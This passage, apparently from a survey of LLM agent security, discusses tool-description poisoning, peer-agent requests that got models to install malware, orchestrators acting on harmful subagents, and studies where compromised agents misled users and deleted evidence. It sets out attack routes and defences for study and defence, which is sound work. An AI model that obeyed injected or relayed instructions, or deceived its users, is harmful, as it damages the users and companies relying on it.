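They also considered rejecting descriptions with unusual wording, but the attacker's text was on average more predictable than the genuine descriptions. Combining predictability with length separated the two groups fairly well, since the manipulated descriptions were usually much longer. An attacker who knew about this filter could probably write shorter descriptions.

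Pinning means storing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the approved description and refusing any other version until someone reviews it. This should catch the change in Microsoft's invoice example, but it doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious. It also doesn't detect changes to code on the vendor's server.

At the rate of change PromptArmor measured, a company with 20 connectors would have about nine new descriptions to review every six weeks. That seems manageable for a small team, although reviewers who approve many harmless changes may stop reading them carefully.

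Permissions limit what a deceived agent can do, but permission to use a tool is often too coarse. The most successful attacks in MCPTox changed the recipient or another input of a call the user wanted, so permission checks have to cover the inputs too. If the kitchen company's payment tool returns money only to the card that paid for the order, a hostile description can't redirect refunds to another account. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions and automatic checks for sensitive data leaving the company. The Cursor demonstrations show that approval works only if the person can see the whole call.

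Invariant Labs argues that sandboxing a malicious server is irrelevant to the WhatsApp attack, because the agent does the damage with a trusted tool. This is correct about the server, but restricting the agent itself can stop some attacks. The first Cursor attack would have failed if Cursor had been unable to read the private key.

Sandboxing can keep a malicious, locally installed connector away from files it doesn't need. It can't protect data the connector is supposed to receive, so it wouldn't have stopped the Postmark connector from copying emails. If the courier runs the server on its own computers, the kitchen company can't sandbox it and can only limit what the assistant sends.

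Liu and colleagues also saw some agents, mainly DeepSeek and Claude models, notice the damage after an attack and try to undo it, for example by restoring a deleted file. They don't report how often this happened. Truong-Le and colleagues rate these repairs as partial protection, one grade above the LlamaGuard filters. Repairs don't help against theft, because the agent can't take back a private key it has already sent.

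## Attacks that arrive through other agents or reach the user

Suppose the kitchen company splits its refund assistant in two. A support agent reads customers' messages and searches the policy store, and a payments agent holds the refund tool and takes requests from the support agent. This keeps strangers' text away from the tool that moves money, but only if the payments agent doesn't automatically do what the support agent asks. The agents also report to people, who may act on a false report without checking it. In both cases, the main fault can be misplaced trust in the sender.

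### Requests from a peer agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would install malware on the computer they run on. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions dated November 2024 to July 2025, and tried three attack routes.

| Route | Set-up | Models compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user tells an agent with command-line access to run the malware | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
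| Retrieval backdoor | The agent finds the instruction hidden in a document while answering an innocent question | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer request | The agent that reads the document has no command line, so it passes the instruction to a second agent that has one | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The test of harm was strict because the malware had to run and connect to the attacker's machine. But the researchers tried six versions of the prompt, up to three times each, and called a model vulnerable if a single run succeeded. The 100% means that every model failed at least once. In the detailed results, peer requests succeeded in about 81% of the pairings of model and prompt, direct injection in 74% and the retrieval backdoor in 58%.

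The peer route worked with more of the six prompts than direct injection did on six models, fewer on five and the same number on seven. The largest changes were in models that had resisted direct prompts well. Llama 4 refused all six direct prompts but ran the malware for four of the six when they came from a peer agent, and Claude 4 Sonnet went from one to four.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sender. The direct prompts and poisoned documents surrounded the command with manipulative text, such as demands to act at once without confirmation, while the peer agent passed on only the command. A model may have refused the prompts and documents because of that text, whoever sent them. The second agent's standing instructions also told it that other agents would call on it for specific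 operations, so obeying them was part of its assigned role.

A further test on three of the models supports this doubt. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking a network connection. Direct injection and the retrieval backdoor still worked because the models passed extra commands to the tool. The peer request failed on all three models because the second agent extracted the network address and ignored the rest. It succeeded again on all three when the researchers used a file-search tool that can also start other programs, which suggests that the tool's capabilities mattered at least as much as the source of the request.

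*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) offers another explanation. It found that multi-agent frameworks attempted about 95% or more of harmful computer tasks, even with a model that often refuses when used alone. It attributes this to how an orchestrating agent splits up the work. An agent that receives one harmless-looking step can't see what the whole task is for, and it might obey a user just as readily if the user sent only that step.

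### Later tests of trust between agents

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment on 2026 models, but two studies from 2026 test parts of its explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, had one model plan the steps of 30 harmful tasks and a second carry them out. They delivered the plan either as an ordinary message or with a statement that the planner had validated and approved it.

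| Model carrying out the plan | Complied, ordinary message | Complied, plan marked as approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1% | 56.7% |

A peer's approval made two models more compliant and one much less so, which doesn't fit a general rule that models trust other agents. Wording had a more consistent effect. Describing the same harmful aims as routine work and sending them directly, without a planner, raised compliance by 8 to 21 percentage points in all four models, though Claude's increase disappeared in a larger set of tasks. The models were small and produced only text, and another model judged whether they had complied. Three such judges agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.36 to 0.56), so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

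*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3. In each test, an orchestrator had four subagents, one with a harmful goal. When another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful response in an average of 72.0% of cases across 16 combinations of model and agent software. Such conflicts were rare, however. The harmful subagent kept its authority despite a contradiction in 760 of 27,826 runs.

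The software labelled each subagent by whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family, and reversing these labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful response. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because in the paper's examples the models behind them change too. Still, hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried. Their experiment shows that 2026 models can give a peer authority because of its label, but it doesn't compare a peer's request with the same request from a user.

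### Believing a message and having authority to act on it

Suppose the support agent tells the payments agent that a customer wants 5,000 dollars back for a 40-dollar kettle. The message is true, but a customer's request doesn't authorise a payment. Conversely, a manager with authority over refunds may approve one because of a wrong order date. A digital signature would prove who sent either message, but not that its content is true or that the sender has the right to order a refund.

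*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025), a review of agent security, divides an agent's work into three stages. Belief is the picture of the world that the agent forms from its context, intention is the plan it makes, and permission is what the system lets it do. The mismatch arises because permissions usually stay fixed while the reliability of the beliefs and plans changes. For example, an agent that has just read a stranger's web page keeps the same permissions it had before.

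The review proposes to compare trust with risk before each action:

safety margin = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

T_B is trust in the agent's beliefs and T_I is trust in its plan. R_P is the risk of the action, the highest of three scores for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. The agent can proceed if the margin is high, needs a person's consent if it is middling, and is blocked from acting if it is low. In one example from the review, an advertisement contains a hidden instruction for a phone assistant to transfer money. With T_B at 0.09, T_I at 0.3 and R_P at 1, the margin is 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5.

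If no trust score can exceed 1, the same threshold would stop even a transfer that the phone's owner had personally ordered, because an action with the maximum risk can't have a margin above 1. No experiment tests the formula. The formula has no separate term for whether the sender may make the request, so a truthful, well-behaved agent could score highly on a request that it has no right to make.

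*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes controls on what an agent may know and which data may influence its actions from controls on what it may do and on whose authority. Neither kind includes the other, and the payments agent needs both. It should check the order date. It should also require proof that the request comes from someone entitled to a refund, which is the usual remedy for a confused deputy.

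Agents that did not trust each other at all would be useless to one another. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which more trust between agents improved their results but also exposed more information and let permissions expand beyond what anyone had granted. It proposes automatically reducing an agent's permissions as trust in that agent falls. At the kitchen company, for example, the payments agent might stop accepting large refund requests from a support agent that has just opened an unknown attachment.

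### When an agent misleads its user

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often people notice when a compromised agent deceives them. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with nine tasks, and sorted the attacks by three things users take for granted about an agent.

| Boundary | What the user assumes | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent works from genuine information | Hidden text alters a cover letter, a ranking of job candidates, a depression score, a code assessment and a web search |
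| Memory | The agent keeps its knowledge and its tasks in order | A poisoned guide recommends a malicious software package, health details leak into a flight booking, and an email makes the agent send out private data and delete the evidence |
| Action | The agent's tools do what they should | A poisoned tool description adds ten dollars to a competitor's taxi fare |

The 303 participants each did three of the tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning.

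| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A pop-up that interrupts the task when output looks suspicious | 25.0% |

Far fewer people could describe the attack correctly, apparently 2.7% with the single notice and 17.2% with the pop-up, though the paper also labels these figures as rates of noticing.

No group worked without a warning, so the study can't show how much the single notice helped. Only 24% of the people who received it remembered it, which suggests that it did little. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the text describes a random split into 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables list 183, 60 and 60. The published pop-up rates for individual tasks are 15%, 40% and 50%, which would fit a group of 60, with 20 people per task. If the tables are right, the groups weren't balanced, and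 the comparison between warnings is weaker than it looks.

The percentages probably describe tasks rather than people. Li and colleagues put 85 of the 303 participants (28%) in the group that noticed an attack, about twice the overall rate of 14.1% in their tables. If so, the abstract's statement that only 8.6% of participants perceived attacks would understate how many people noticed one, because each participant had three chances.

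The pop-up result is still discouraging, because three-quarters of the attacks went unnoticed even though the researchers had planted them and knew which output was suspicious. A real pop-up would need a detector to identify suspicious output. The pop-up helped most where checking was easy. The noticing rate rose from 9.8% under the single notice to 50% with the web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% with the manipulated taxi fares. Some participants who missed the attacks took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe and trusted it more.

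The evidence that users miss attacks because they trust agents too much is mixed. People who rated their trust in an agent's output as low noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. But they gave these ratings after the task, so noticing the attack may have lowered their trust. Trust measured before the experiment made no difference in one analysis (8.2% against 8.3%), although another found slightly lower initial trust among those who noticed. Some attacks also left little to notice. In the email task, the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so even a very suspicious user might not have found them.

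Knowing that deception is possible may not help much either. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which players question AI agents to find the deceptive one, players were right in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions didn't clearly improve their chances. The agents were playing a part, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary office work, but it gives no reason to think that telling employees to be careful will be enough.

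### The two cases under five schemes

The table applies the schemes' definitions to a genuine agent that passes on a harmful request, as in the 2025 experiment, and to a compromised agent that deceives its user.

| Scheme | Harmful request from a peer | Deceived user |
|---|---|---|
| ATFAA | T6, possibly T4 | T7 |
| AgentFence | A9, possibly A8 or A14 | No class |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | ASI03, ASI05 or ASI07 | ASI09 |
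| Layered model | Coordination layer | No layer for the user |
| Eight-class review | C4, possibly C1 | No class |

ATFAA's trust domain is too narrow for most boundary crossings, but it suits these two cases. However, T6 mainly covers false identities and stolen credentials, and the peer in the 2025 experiment was who it appeared to be, so T4, unauthorised action, describes the result better. The mislabelled subagents in the experiment by Mao and colleagues are a clearer example of T6.

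Among AgentFence's attack classes, A9 (delegation attacks) has the name that best fits the peer request. A8 (role confusion) would fit if the receiving agent mistook the sender for a supervisor, and A14 (authorization confusion) would fit if it recognised the sender but misjudged the sender's rights. The choice affects how serious the problem looks, because AgentFence reports average break rates of 0.18 for A9 and 0.54 for A14. However, the A14 rate conflicts with the paper's own labels.

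A team that classified the 2025 attack under OWASP's ASI07, the entry for forged or altered messages, might encrypt and sign every message, which wouldn't have stopped the attack. As Chu points out, an attacker doesn't need access to the channel between agents, because the compromised agent spreads the attack through its normal messages. ASI03 is more useful because it leads the team to ask whether one agent can use another's powers. ASI05 fits because the receiving agent ran harmful code.

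The eight-class review uses C4 only for compromises that depend on interaction between agents. Fifteen of the 18 models also ran the malware when they read the poisoned document themselves, so for those models the second agent was arguably just another step in a prompt injection (C1). Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 did not run the malware after reading the document but did when the request came from the second agent, so C4 is the better label for attacks on them. Someone classifying the attack could therefore label it differently depending on the model.

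AgentFence, the layered model and the eight-class review have no category for a deceived user, so they would classify such an attack by how the attacker compromised the agent. HAT-Lab's hidden text in a CV would be C1, and its poisoned taxi tool would be C2. The leak of health details into a flight booking might not count as an attack, because the agent carried them from one task to the next and no attacker was involved.

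HAT-Lab also uses "trust boundary" differently. Its three boundaries are assumptions in a user's mind, unlike the seven that Chen and colleagues describe. The first of those seven concerns what the user asks of the agent, and none is specifically about what the agent tells the user.

### A kind of vulnerability or a place that attacks pass through

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) gives trust between agents a separate heading that covers identity, negotiation and collusion. The best argument for making trust-boundary violations a third kind of vulnerability, beside cognitive and operational ones, is that they can occur without the other two. Suppose the courier's agent sends the payments agent a refund request for a 40-dollar kettle that a customer bought 21 days ago. The kettle is broken, the order is genuine and the amount is correct. The payments agent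 has accurate information about the order and the refund tool stays within its limits, so the only fault is that a courier has no right to order refunds.

The experiment with family labels provides some evidence that defenders can miss an influence on the orchestrator if they look only for false claims and faulty tools. The labels changed which subagent's response the orchestrator obtained, although they contained no instructions or facts about the task.

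The opposing view is that a trust boundary is a location, and that the fault occurring there is always of a more specific kind. In the courier's case, if the software should have checked the courier's rights, the missing check is an operational fault, which Zhang and colleagues' runtime scheme already covers under authentication and authorisation. If the company left that judgement to the model and the model judged wrongly, the fault is cognitive. Calling it a trust-boundary violation leaves open which of the two the company should repair.

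A separate class for misplaced trust would also be hard to keep small. *Trust-Authorization Mismatch* attributes a range of attacks, from prompt injection to tool poisoning, to the same gap between trust and permissions. If that is right, the class would include nearly everything in this field. A narrower definition can scatter related faults across categories. Nguyen and colleagues include "Trust Exploitation" among their nine categories, but they put approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them, under the coupling of agents and tools. They put faults in identity and provenance in a third category.

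Treating the boundary as a location seems more useful for attacks on agents, because an analyst can record where the message gained too much authority and separately state whether the model or the software should have stopped it. The four-part record already has a field for the boundary. This view also fits the test with restricted tools, in which the same trusting agent did harm with one tool but not with another.

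The case for a separate class is stronger for attacks that deceive the user. Cognitive and operational vulnerabilities are both weaknesses of the agent, but in these attacks a person holds the mistaken belief. An employee who pays a false invoice on an agent's advice may do so through the bank's own website, where the company's limits on the agent don't apply. Fixing the agent would prevent that deception, but the employee would be just as likely to believe the next one. The company could instead require employees to confirm new bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file, which works whether the false details came from an agent, an email or a colleague.
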